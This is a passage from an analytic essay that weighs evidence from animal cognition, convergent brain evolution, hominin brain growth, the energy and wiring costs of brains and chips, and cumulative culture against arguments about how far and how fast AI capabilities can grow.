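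Octopuses are much more distantly related to us. Shulman and Bostrom put our last common ancestor at least 560 million years ago, while Scientific American gives more than 600 million. Shulman and Bostrom describe that ancestor as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses can solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, according to Scientific American's *The Mind of an Octopus*. *Evolution of cephalopod nervous systems* rejects theories that big brains evolve only in long-lived animals that care for their young and live in complex societies, because none of that is true of octopuses and their relatives.

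Insects descend from the same wormlike ancestor, and a bumblebee's brain has under a million neurons. Loukola and colleagues (2017) let bumblebees watch a trained bee roll a ball to the middle of a platform for a sugar reward. The trained bee always used the farthest of three balls. The watchers then used the nearest one, even when it was a different colour, so they did more than copy a movement. How much thought this requires is debatable. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, note that comparative psychologists want to know whether simple, low-level explanations are enough for feats like these.

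| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | About 257 billion in one African elephant, nearly all in the cerebellum |
| Whales and dolphins | Just under 100 million years ago | About 37 billion in a pilot whale's neocortex |
| Crows and parrots | About 320 million years ago | About 2 billion in a raven |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | About 500 million |
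| Bees | At least 560 million years ago | Just under 1 million |

Humans have about 86 billion neurons. As the table shows, elephants have three times as many and ravens have a small fraction of either, which is a reason to be cautious about treating any one number as a measure of intelligence.

Humans became more intelligent than ravens, elephants and chimpanzees, using the same kind of brain tissue as other primates. So even if those three lineages all stopped at roughly the same level, that level is not a limit on minds in general. It may only be the point at which more intelligence no longer led to more offspring.

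### Similar circuits, built differently

Two intelligent species could both have inherited the brain structures behind their intelligence from a common ancestor. Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons at the surface of the brain. In birds, the same general region, the pallium, contains clumps of neurons instead, and anatomists long took this as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex.

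In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped the wiring of the dorsal ventricular ridge, a clump of neurons in the bird brain, and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts the dispute, which researchers took up again in three papers in Science in February 2025.

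In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues worked out when and where the neurons form. They injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that enters a cell's DNA only while the cell is copying it. The chemical marks neurons born around the time of the injection, so the researchers could see where each batch ended up. They compared the chicks with mice and geckos.

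The sensory circuit has three stations in both birds and mammals. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The second combines them, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse become the combining station, while the last to form in the chick play no part in sensory processing. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved this circuit separately.

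*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) compared gene activity in 91,829 cells from the adult chicken pallium with gene activity in cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, had a clear counterpart in the mouse. So did excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons, in the region around the hippocampus, an area involved in memory. Excitatory neurons in most other regions had diverged.

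Researchers also found that neurons in two separate parts of the chicken pallium become more alike as they mature. Even within a single animal, then, similar adult cells can develop from different starting points, which makes it more plausible that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits independently.

In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognise types of brain cell in humans, mice and chickens from their enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. They then tested the mouse and human networks on chicken DNA. Supporting cells matched almost one to one, and inhibitory neurons matched closely. Excitatory neurons were less alike. The best match among them was between the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium, and the deep layers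 of the mammalian neocortex, a resemblance that Zaremba and colleagues also found.

Together, the papers suggest that the inhibitory neurons, much of the hippocampus and perhaps some deep-layer cells came from the common ancestor, and that the sensory circuits then evolved more than once. Specialists still disagree about who was right. In interviews with Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches sided with Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün thought the findings fit Karten's ideas better.

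The papers are good evidence that this kind of neural circuit can evolve more than once. They do not show that intelligence evolved twice, as headlines have claimed, because the circuits that the researchers studied process sensory information, and chickens, mice and geckos are not known for their reasoning. The idea that ravens reason in the same way as apes is still a guess based on their behaviour.

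### From crows to humans

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that convergence is so common that evolution was very likely to produce something like human intelligence. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver disagrees in *Paleontological Tests* (2008), pointing out that human-like intelligence arose only once, even though Australia, South America and Madagascar each spent tens of millions of years in isolation with plenty of animals that might have evolved it. He argues that humans who expect it elsewhere are generalising from their own distinctive trait, as elephants would be if they expected evolution everywhere to favour long trunks.

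They disagree partly because they have different traits in mind. Learning, memory and tool use evolved repeatedly, as Conway Morris would expect, but language and cumulative technology did not. Both views could be right if it is easy for evolution to get from a worm's abilities to a crow's, but hard to get from a crow's to an engineer's.

Shulman lists that as one of three readings of the animal evidence. A second is that human-level intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve. The third is that the wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and every clever animal since has benefited from that luck.

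A trait can evolve many times and still depend on an unlikely event in a common ancestor. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and Mills and colleagues quote the biologist Ernst Mayr's conclusion that evolving them is "not at all improbable". But all of these eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, such as PAX6, which the common ancestor already had, so we can't tell from the 40 origins whether opsins were a fluke. Neurons could also be a fluke, since nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom. All these lineages also shared whatever advantages Earth's geology and position gave them.

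This gap seriously weakens the argument about evolution, but it matters less for the argument about AI. The units in an artificial neural network are far simpler than living neurons, and engineers could build them without relying on a rare evolutionary event. Networks of these units now write software and prove theorems. So even if real neurons have some hidden feature that was very hard to evolve, a great deal of intelligence is possible without it.

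Animal designs may also fail to scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but are useless for most other tasks. A crow's brain might likewise have no smooth path to a human level, and its independent origin would then add little to the feasibility argument. Test scores cannot rule this out. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the original primate tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, the children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, although they did much better on the social ones. Since a child can grow up to be an engineer and a chimpanzee cannot, the physical tasks don't measure everything that an engineer needs.

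Crows might have stopped becoming more intelligent for reasons unrelated to the design of their brains, since flight limits the weight of a bird's head and crows have no hands. Biologists haven't been able to test a crow with a larger brain, but engineers can enlarge a network and see whether it improves.

Lineweaver relies on the absence of other technological species, which could have a cause other than the difficulty of evolving one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first technological species may usually prevent others from emerging, which would be another priority effect. Humans, for example, have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and driven many other species extinct. If this pattern is typical, most evolved observers will find themselves the only technological species on their planets, even where intelligence like theirs evolves easily.

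Pre-emption by humans cannot explain why no animal built a civilisation 30 million years ago. But the first technological species on a planet will always find that none came before it. The absence of earlier ones therefore shows only how long the first took to appear, and a wait of tens of millions of years does not indicate a hard step. Lineweaver's isolated continents are good evidence that human-like intelligence does not arise quickly wherever there are clever animals, but weak evidence that it is extremely improbable.

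The animal evidence supports a narrower claim than Conway Morris's. The evolution of crow, elephant and octopus abilities from simple nervous systems probably involved no very improbable step, unless that step produced something all three inherited. The evidence doesn't settle whether the final stretch to human intelligence involved one.

### Neural networks that converge

AI researchers have found a possible parallel in separately trained networks that come to represent things in similar ways. Hecker and colleagues found a clear case while studying brain cells. They trained five networks, two on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data. They then gave all five a stretch of mouse DNA that controls a gene in the brain's immune cells, and calculated which letters each network relied on. The five networks largely relied on the same letters. Changing those letters in living mouse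 cells reduced the DNA's activity, which confirmed that the networks had identified letters that matter to its function.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that this happens in AI generally, and that models converge on one shared representation of the world as they improve. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether each pair of models placed the same items close together. Agreement rose as the language models got better, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) found stronger agreement among models that turn text into lists of numbers. Jha and colleagues learned to translate one model's numbers into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both, which would hardly be possible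 if the two models arranged texts in completely unrelated ways.

Other researchers have found less agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the similarity is due to chance. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, although the items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. The networks that people had bred by repeated selection were tidy inside, while those trained by gradient descent were tangled. Identical behaviour can evidently come from very different internal structures, and the same concern applies to comparisons of ravens and apes.

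The observation selection effect does not affect convergence among networks, since AI researchers would exist whether or not their networks converged. This convergence is also much easier to test, because anyone with enough computing power can train another network from a new random start. But the networks are less independent than crows and octopuses. Most share a basic design and a training method, and many learn from overlapping collections of text and images, all of which people made. When two language models represent the world in similar ways, they may have learned the same structure in the world, or they may both have learned how humans describe it. Models that learn without human text or labels would provide better evidence for distinguishing these explanations.

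## Brain size and anatomy: small changes, large gains and physical limits

Only one lineage went from ape-level abilities to engineering, and most of the physical evidence of how it did so consists of skulls. People draw opposite conclusions about AI from this evidence. Our ancestors' brains grew three- or fourfold while their abilities grew far more, which suggests to some that relatively small changes can produce large gains. Others take the fact that brains then stopped growing as evidence that minds cannot get much better than ours.

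### What changed in the brain

Hominins are the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest had brains of about 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review of the space inside hominin skulls. The average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age. Some late hominin species still had small brains (*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, 2024).

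| Hominin | When it lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | About 7 million years ago | About 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | About 3 million years ago | About 450 ml |
| *Homo naledi* | At the same time as Neanderthals | 465–610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 years ago | About 430 ml |
| Neanderthals | Until about 40,000 years ago | 1,350–1,500 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* | Until today | 1,350–1,500 ml |

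Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined brain volumes from fourteen studies and found two bursts of growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little between the bursts or from 3.2 to 2 million years ago. The typical change from one generation to the next was 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly what biologists measure in living populations, so ordinary evolution is fast enough to explain the growth in human brain size.

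A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's about 1.4 kilograms. Their neuron counts differ by a similar factor. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees, 33 billion for gorillas and 86 billion for humans.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped produce many such counts by dissolving brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei and counting a sample. In most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain mass. In primates, neurons are not much larger in larger brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, reports that the human brain fits the primate pattern. Its mass and its volumes of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, and white matter, the long-distance wiring, are what they would expect for a primate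 with that many neurons. On this evidence, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, unusual mainly for its total number of neurons.

The human cortex has a typical share of the brain's neurons for a mammal. It contains about 16 billion, or 19% of the total, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) gives a range of 12 to 25% for most mammals. These counts are rough, since three studies of the human cortex got averages from 10 to 21 billion, and some people had twice as many neurons as others.

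Growth of this kind may need little new design. Neurons develop from precursor cells that first multiply by dividing in two. Fewer than two extra rounds of division would triple their number. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (2020) suggests that small changes in gene regulation prolonged this stage in our ancestors. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) proposes a different cause, extra copies of a short DNA sequence that codes for part of a protein.

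The gene ARHGAP11B provides more direct evidence. It arose when part of an older gene was copied after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and a change to a single DNA letter gave it a new function. When researchers put it into marmoset fetuses in 2020, the animals' cortex grew larger and more folded. The researchers did not let the fetuses come to term, so nobody tested whether the larger cortex would have made the marmosets more intelligent. Humans and chimpanzees also differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA. One change that enlarges a brain is therefore poor evidence that only a few changes made the human mind.

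### The argument from growth

The simplest argument for rapid gains is that a brain three or four times larger, with few changes in design, enabled our ancestors to go from making stone tools to landing on the Moon, so increases in brain size cannot have had diminishing returns. Herculano-Houzel's finding makes this argument appealing because it suggests that evolution mostly enlarged an existing design. AI companies have also made large capability gains by enlarging their neural networks.

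Yudkowsky's argument is more careful and rejects the premise about design. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, the evolutionary path would probably have been much shorter, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. Neuron counts cannot refute this, because two networks with the same number of units can compute very different things.

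Yudkowsky uses brain size as evidence of how much our ancestors benefited from extra thinking. An animal has a limited supply of energy, and selection should divide it so that one more unit would help the animal about as much in the brain as in the immune system or any other part of the body. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If our ancestors were already clever enough to outwit a deer and gained nothing from being cleverer, selection would then shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, their brains grew. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains must have produced substantially better thinking, and that better thinking must have led to more offspring.

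A small model makes it easier to see how much follows. Let B be the size of the brain, e the efficiency of its algorithms and c the cost of each unit of brain, and suppose that the benefit of thinking rises with the square root of eB. Reproductive success is then

W = √(eB) − cB

It is highest where one more unit of brain adds as much benefit as cost, which happens at

B* = e / (4c²)

Returns diminish in this model, because four times as much thinking brings only twice the benefit. The best brain size still quadruples if the algorithms become four times as efficient. So the growth of the brain shows only that returns did not diminish too steeply, not that they stayed constant. If the benefit rose with the logarithm of eB, the best size would be 1/c, so better algorithms would not have enlarged the brain.

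Yudkowsky accepts that we can infer very little from the growth in brain size about the return on size alone. He uses it to argue against the idea behind the intelligence fizzle, that each gain requires exponentially more hardware. The gains from five million years of evolution required brains about four times larger, not a hundred times. This is a good objection to treating the idea as a law of nature, but it does not show that AI will not need exponentially more hardware at higher levels of capability.

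The model also allows for a larger brain without better algorithms, since B* quadruples if c halves. Brains probably did become easier to fuel, because cooked food provides more energy. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that a shortage of energy limits the number of neurons in other apes and that our ancestors overcame this shortage. Some of the growth in brain size may therefore reflect a better diet, which would weaken Yudkowsky's inference about the value of thinking.

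It would be weaker still if selection did not favour larger brains in the first place. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) tested six models of evolution on the shapes of *Homo* skulls. Random drift and long periods of stasis fitted the braincase better than steady selection in one direction. The sample was 87 skulls, according to *The Evolution of The Human Skull May Have Been Very Different* (Nield, 2026). Harvati proposes asking when our ancestors broke free of constraints, instead of why selection kept pushing them towards bigger brains. In the model, breaking free of constraints would be a fall in c.

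Other studies found more evidence of selection. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analyzed 285 measurements of brain volume, allowing for body size, and found that brains grew within species over time, and faster in later species. *Is the human chin a spandrel?* (2026) compared human skulls with those of other apes, rejected drift as an explanation for the overall difference and found direct selection for a larger braincase. The results may be compatible, because selection that varies in strength and direction can look much like drift when researchers have only a few groups of fossils to compare. Selection probably favored larger brains at least some of the time, but it seems unlikely to have done so steadily throughout.

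### What brain mass leaves out

Brain size is also a crude measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain no larger than a great ape's. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* (2014) notes that tool use began before the main growth in brain size. Among living people, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured IQ, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation, even before allowing for other causes such as childhood nutrition. Yudkowsky writes that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size.

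Human evolution alone cannot show how much brain growth contributed to our abilities, because our ancestors' diet, hands and language changed too, and no other lineage had the same brain growth without those changes. Culture may also explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If so, the achievements of billions of people who share knowledge are a bad measure of what one larger brain can do.

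Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, used brain size more loosely in December 2024. He was accepting an award at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where Dastin (2024) reported his main claim for Reuters, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Sutskever showed a plot of brain mass against body mass for many animals. On logarithmic axes, a relationship of the form

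brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

appears as a straight line with slope b. Most mammals lay near one line, while the hominids lay on a steeper one. In a transcript that *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* reproduces, Sutskever calls this a precedent for "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling". The suggestion, as Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* explains it, was that AI researchers might also find new ways to scale.

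*An observation on self-play* connects the plot to a 2017 talk by Sutskever. In it, he proposed that rivalry with other humans had driven the growth of the brain more than danger from lions had, and that AI systems could similarly improve by competing with each other.

The evidence for the steeper line is weaker than the slide suggests. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* (2016) fitted the same kind of equation to 12 hominin species and got a slope of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.33. The slope for monkeys, apes and their close relatives is 0.71, so the hominin slope may not be different. *Homo sapiens* did have a much larger brain than its body mass predicts, but one outlying species isn't enough to establish a new scaling law.

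The line for other mammals isn't straight either. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) studied 1,504 species and found a curve that flattens as bodies get larger. Fitting straight lines had produced apparent differences between groups, which the curve explains. After allowing for the curve, they still found that relative brain mass on the branch leading to humans had evolved 23 times faster than the mammalian background rate. Sutskever was therefore right that something unusual happened to our ancestors. But neither axis measures intelligence, and an AI model has no body mass, so we cannot use the plot to predict how much a new training method would improve a model.

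### Size or architecture

In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) argue that a brain's design matters more than its size. Werbos developed backpropagation, the calculation that provides the slopes for gradient descent, in 1974. They sort mammal brains into four levels, rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whales and dolphins), and claim that no lineage moved up a level by enlarging its brain without changing the design.

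Its best evidence comes from measurements of ten species whose brains range in size from a shrew's to a human's. Neurons send signals by letting charged atoms through channels in their membranes. In nine of the species, larger neurons had more densely packed channels, which kept the capacity for electrical current per cubic millimetre of cortex constant. Human neurons had far fewer channels than expected from this pattern. Werbos and Wack suggest that our ancestors saved energy this way and may have used it for long-distance wiring. If so, Herculano-Houzel's counts miss an important difference, because a brain can have the number of neurons expected for a primate even if those neurons work differently.

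The hierarchy as a whole is much more speculative. Werbos and Wack define its levels by architecture, so the levels differ in architecture by definition. They also decline to rank the animals' cognition, and nobody has recorded activity in a cetacean brain during complex behaviour. The channel measurements are a good reason to doubt that larger size alone explains the gains in human cognition, but size may still have contributed a lot, since the human brain became larger as well as different.

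### Why brains stopped growing

Human brains eventually stopped getting larger, which looks like evidence for the ceiling argument. If even larger brains would have made our ancestors more intelligent, selection would presumably have kept enlarging them.

Some researchers think brains have even shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports a fall of about 10%, or 100–150 ml, in the last 10,000 years. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021) notes that smaller bodies do not account for all of it. In a 2021 paper, DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people needed less brain once they could rely on the knowledge of a large society. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. Even if the shrinkage is real, it happened while people were inventing writing and mathematics,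 so it is weak evidence of a limit on intelligence.

*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), an essay by Miles in the magazine Philosophy Now, gives a different reason for a ceiling on intelligence. Miles argues that cooperation among clever animals breaks down in large groups because cleverer animals are better at cheating. Our ancestors escaped this limit when language and shared ideas let them form much larger groups. From then on, culture held the groups together, so natural selection could no longer make people smarter. Miles concludes that naturally evolved beings anywhere will have an average IQ of around 100, like ours.

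However, selection continues after culture begins, though culture can change which heritable differences matter. The figure of 100 is also meaningless for aliens, because test designers set the average of their reference population at 100. More importantly for AI, Miles describes a halt in selection, not an obstacle to better thinking. The essay limits its claim to minds that evolve naturally and treats advanced AI as a possible danger.

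The earlier model shows the general problem with the ceiling argument, which is that a halt in brain growth is not evidence of an absolute ceiling, a level at which extra brain would add nothing even if it had no drawbacks. Growth stops at B*, where the drawbacks of one more unit of brain equal its benefits, but a larger brain would still think better because √(eB) keeps rising with B. B* is therefore a local optimum, the best size for a particular set of drawbacks.

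The model also measures benefit in offspring, and the number of offspring need not closely follow intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann had only one child. A smarter hunter-gatherer may also have had to share the benefits with the whole group while meeting all of the brain's extra energy needs alone.

### The costs of a brain, and of a machine

**Energy.** The human brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 410 kilocalories a day. The paper *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* estimated the blood supply of hominin brains from the holes in the skull that the main arteries pass through. Blood flow rose with brain volume to the power of 1.41, so a brain three times larger received nearly five times as much blood. An ape that already spends much of its day eating has little time left to eat the extra food such an increase would require.

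Energy also constrains AI companies. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can draw up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, and companies train models on many thousands of chips at once. Electricity is a large cost, and getting enough of it can delay a new data centre. But a company can buy far more energy than any animal could eat, so we can't infer a limit on AI from the brain's 20 watts.

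**Birth.** A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The traditional theory, called the obstetrical dilemma, is that upright walking favours a narrow pelvis and a large brain favours a wide one, so human babies have to be born early, with brains less than 30% of adult size. Dunsworth and colleagues disputed this in 2012. They calculated that a newborn with 40% of its adult brain size, as in chimpanzees, would need a birth canal only about 3 centimetres wider. They argued instead that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother can supply. Later experiments found that people with wider hips do not use more energy to walk or run. Defenders of the older theory reply that a wider opening would give the organs above it less support.

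The pelvis does not set a hard limit on adult brain size, because human brains do most of their growing after birth, and it does not constrain machines at all. Yudkowsky also notes that some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

**Slow maturation.** A large brain takes years to grow and train, and parents have to feed the child throughout. The economist Arthur Robson argues in a 2001 paper, quoted by Econlib, that hunter-gatherers could not have recouped this investment if they had died as young as chimpanzees do. Longer lives and larger brains therefore had to evolve together. An AI model also takes a large investment before it is useful, and its developer has to recover the money before a better model replaces it. But the developer can copy a trained model onto as many computers as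 it can afford, whereas each child's brain has to be grown and trained from scratch.

**Wiring.** A brain with N neurons has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the pairs. With 86 billion neurons and about 10¹⁴ connections, the human brain can directly connect at most one pair in 37 million. Even this sparse wiring takes up a lot of space. According to measurements that Werbos and Wack cite, the volume of white matter across 59 mammal species rises with the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23, so ten times as much grey matter comes with about 17 times as much white matter. White matter has less than 7% of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals and nearly 80% in whales and elephants.

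Primates reduced the amount of white matter they need by connecting a smaller fraction of their neurons over long distances. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that primates have less white matter than rodents with the same number of cortical neurons. However, *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (2021) compared 14 primate species and found that larger brains had sparser long-range connections and that signals in those brains had to take longer routes.

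Werbos and Wack see the same problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every piece of a text with every other, so the computation it needs rises with the square of the text's length. The parallel with brains is loose, because the extra computation comes from longer texts, not larger models. Communication between chips is a closer parallel. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers divide it among many, and the chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the problem in a way that resembles the primate remedy, by sending each piece of text through only a few parts of the network. Unlike evolution, which has to modify a brain that already works, engineers can also redesign the connections between chips.

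Signals have further to travel in a larger brain, and nerve fibres carry them at only 1 to 100 metres per second. A signal between the two halves of a human brain takes from a few milliseconds to more than 15. In a brain ten times wider, the slowest crossings could take 150 milliseconds unless the fibres were thicker and faster, and thicker fibres take up more space. Light in an optical fibre crosses a kilometre-long data centre in about 5 microseconds.

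Delay still affects machines, because their parts are fast too. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so even a slow signal crosses the brain in the time of only about three firings. A chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second goes through 10,000 cycles while a signal crosses that data centre. Relative to the speed of its parts, a large data centre is therefore much more spread out than a brain. It is better suited to work that engineers can divide into pieces than to long chains of steps in which distant chips must repeatedly exchange data.

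**Heat.** Nearly all the energy a brain or a chip uses turns into heat. The human brain's twenty watts is a modest amount for a body to remove, and there is little sign that heat stopped the growth of human brains. Heat is a bigger problem for chips, because each one produces hundreds of watts in a few square centimetres. Engineers can cool chips with liquid or spread them out, but spreading them out lengthens the connections.

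**Training data.** Machines are also limited by the supply of training data, a constraint with no close equivalent in anatomy. A larger network needs more to learn from, and people have written only so much. Sutskever expected pre-training to end because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". This limits pre-training, but developers have since relied more on other methods, such as letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

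Physics limits how much computation a given amount of power can support, but that limit is far above what the brain does. At temperature T, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's 10¹⁴ connections are each active about once a second, so 20 watts could support about 70 million erasures for every signal that crosses a connection. No engineer knows how to build a machine anywhere near that limit, and more operations do not guarantee better thinking. But a ceiling at the human level would have to come from something other than the energy that computation requires.

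## Culture and the speed of human progress

The human brain reached its present size long before people did most of the things that set them apart from other animals. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, and everyone lived by hunting and gathering for roughly 96% of the time since. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago and human flight in 1783. Brains did not grow over the past 12,000 years and may have shrunk.

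The usual explanation for the late acceleration is cumulative culture, learned knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of splitting the atom, which nobody could do from scratch in one lifetime, or even think of trying.

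If culture caused most of the human leap, the leap is weaker evidence that a modest improvement in an AI's design could produce a huge capability gain. But culture may itself be a precedent for AI capability gains, if machines could start to build on each other's knowledge as people did.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Almost every human grows up among other people, so researchers cannot simply compare an adult without culture with an adult ape. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, instead tested children aged two and a half, several years before they would learn reading or arithmetic at school.

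The researchers wanted to test two explanations of human intelligence against each other. Under the general intelligence hypothesis, our larger brains improve every kind of thinking, so children should outperform apes on every task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use those skills to acquire most of the other abilities apes lack. If so, at some age children should outperform apes only on social tasks.

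The study included 105 children from a German city, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a centre in Indonesia. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The figures are the average share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
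| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern is less clear than the averages suggest. About half of the social gap comes from copying, which the researchers measured with only three trials. Without those trials, the children's social average falls to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49%.

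Chimpanzees and children tied overall on the tasks about causes and tools, but their results on individual tasks differed widely. When the task was to use a stick to reach a reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. The children did better on the other three tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

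The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed largely as well as apes with much bigger brains. If macaques and chimpanzees get such similar scores, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is not strong evidence that the two are equally intelligent outside social life. The chimpanzees compared with toddlers were also ten years old on average, so they were nearly grown, while the toddlers' brains had years of development left.

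Social learning and general intelligence may not be as separate as the two hypotheses imply. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans solved problems better. The researchers think that when a species has many chances to learn from others, selection improves its learning in general, including what each animal can work out alone. The evidence covers only two species, but if they are right, some of the human advantage in individual intelligence is a result of culture.

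### How groups gain and lose knowledge

Cases of adults cut off from their culture show more directly how much people depend on it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes several in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in central Australia and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The Yandruwandha used an elaborate procedure to remove most of its toxicity. The explorers followed only part of it and wasted away despite eating plenty. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

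Whole groups can lose knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, although they needed both and must have remembered what they looked like. They went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from the Baffin Island area arrived and taught them how to make both.

Some simple arithmetic shows why small differences in copying can matter so much. Let K be the amount of useful knowledge in a group, p the fraction that each generation passes on to the next, and i the amount that each generation discovers unaided. After one generation

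K(new) = pK + i

The total stops growing when losses equal discoveries, which happens at

K* = i / (1 − p)

A group that passes on 90% of its knowledge to each new generation ends up with ten times what one generation can discover, and passing on 95% raises that to twenty times.

Existing knowledge also helps people to make new discoveries. If each unit of knowledge leads to g new units per generation, then

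K(new) = (p + g)K + i

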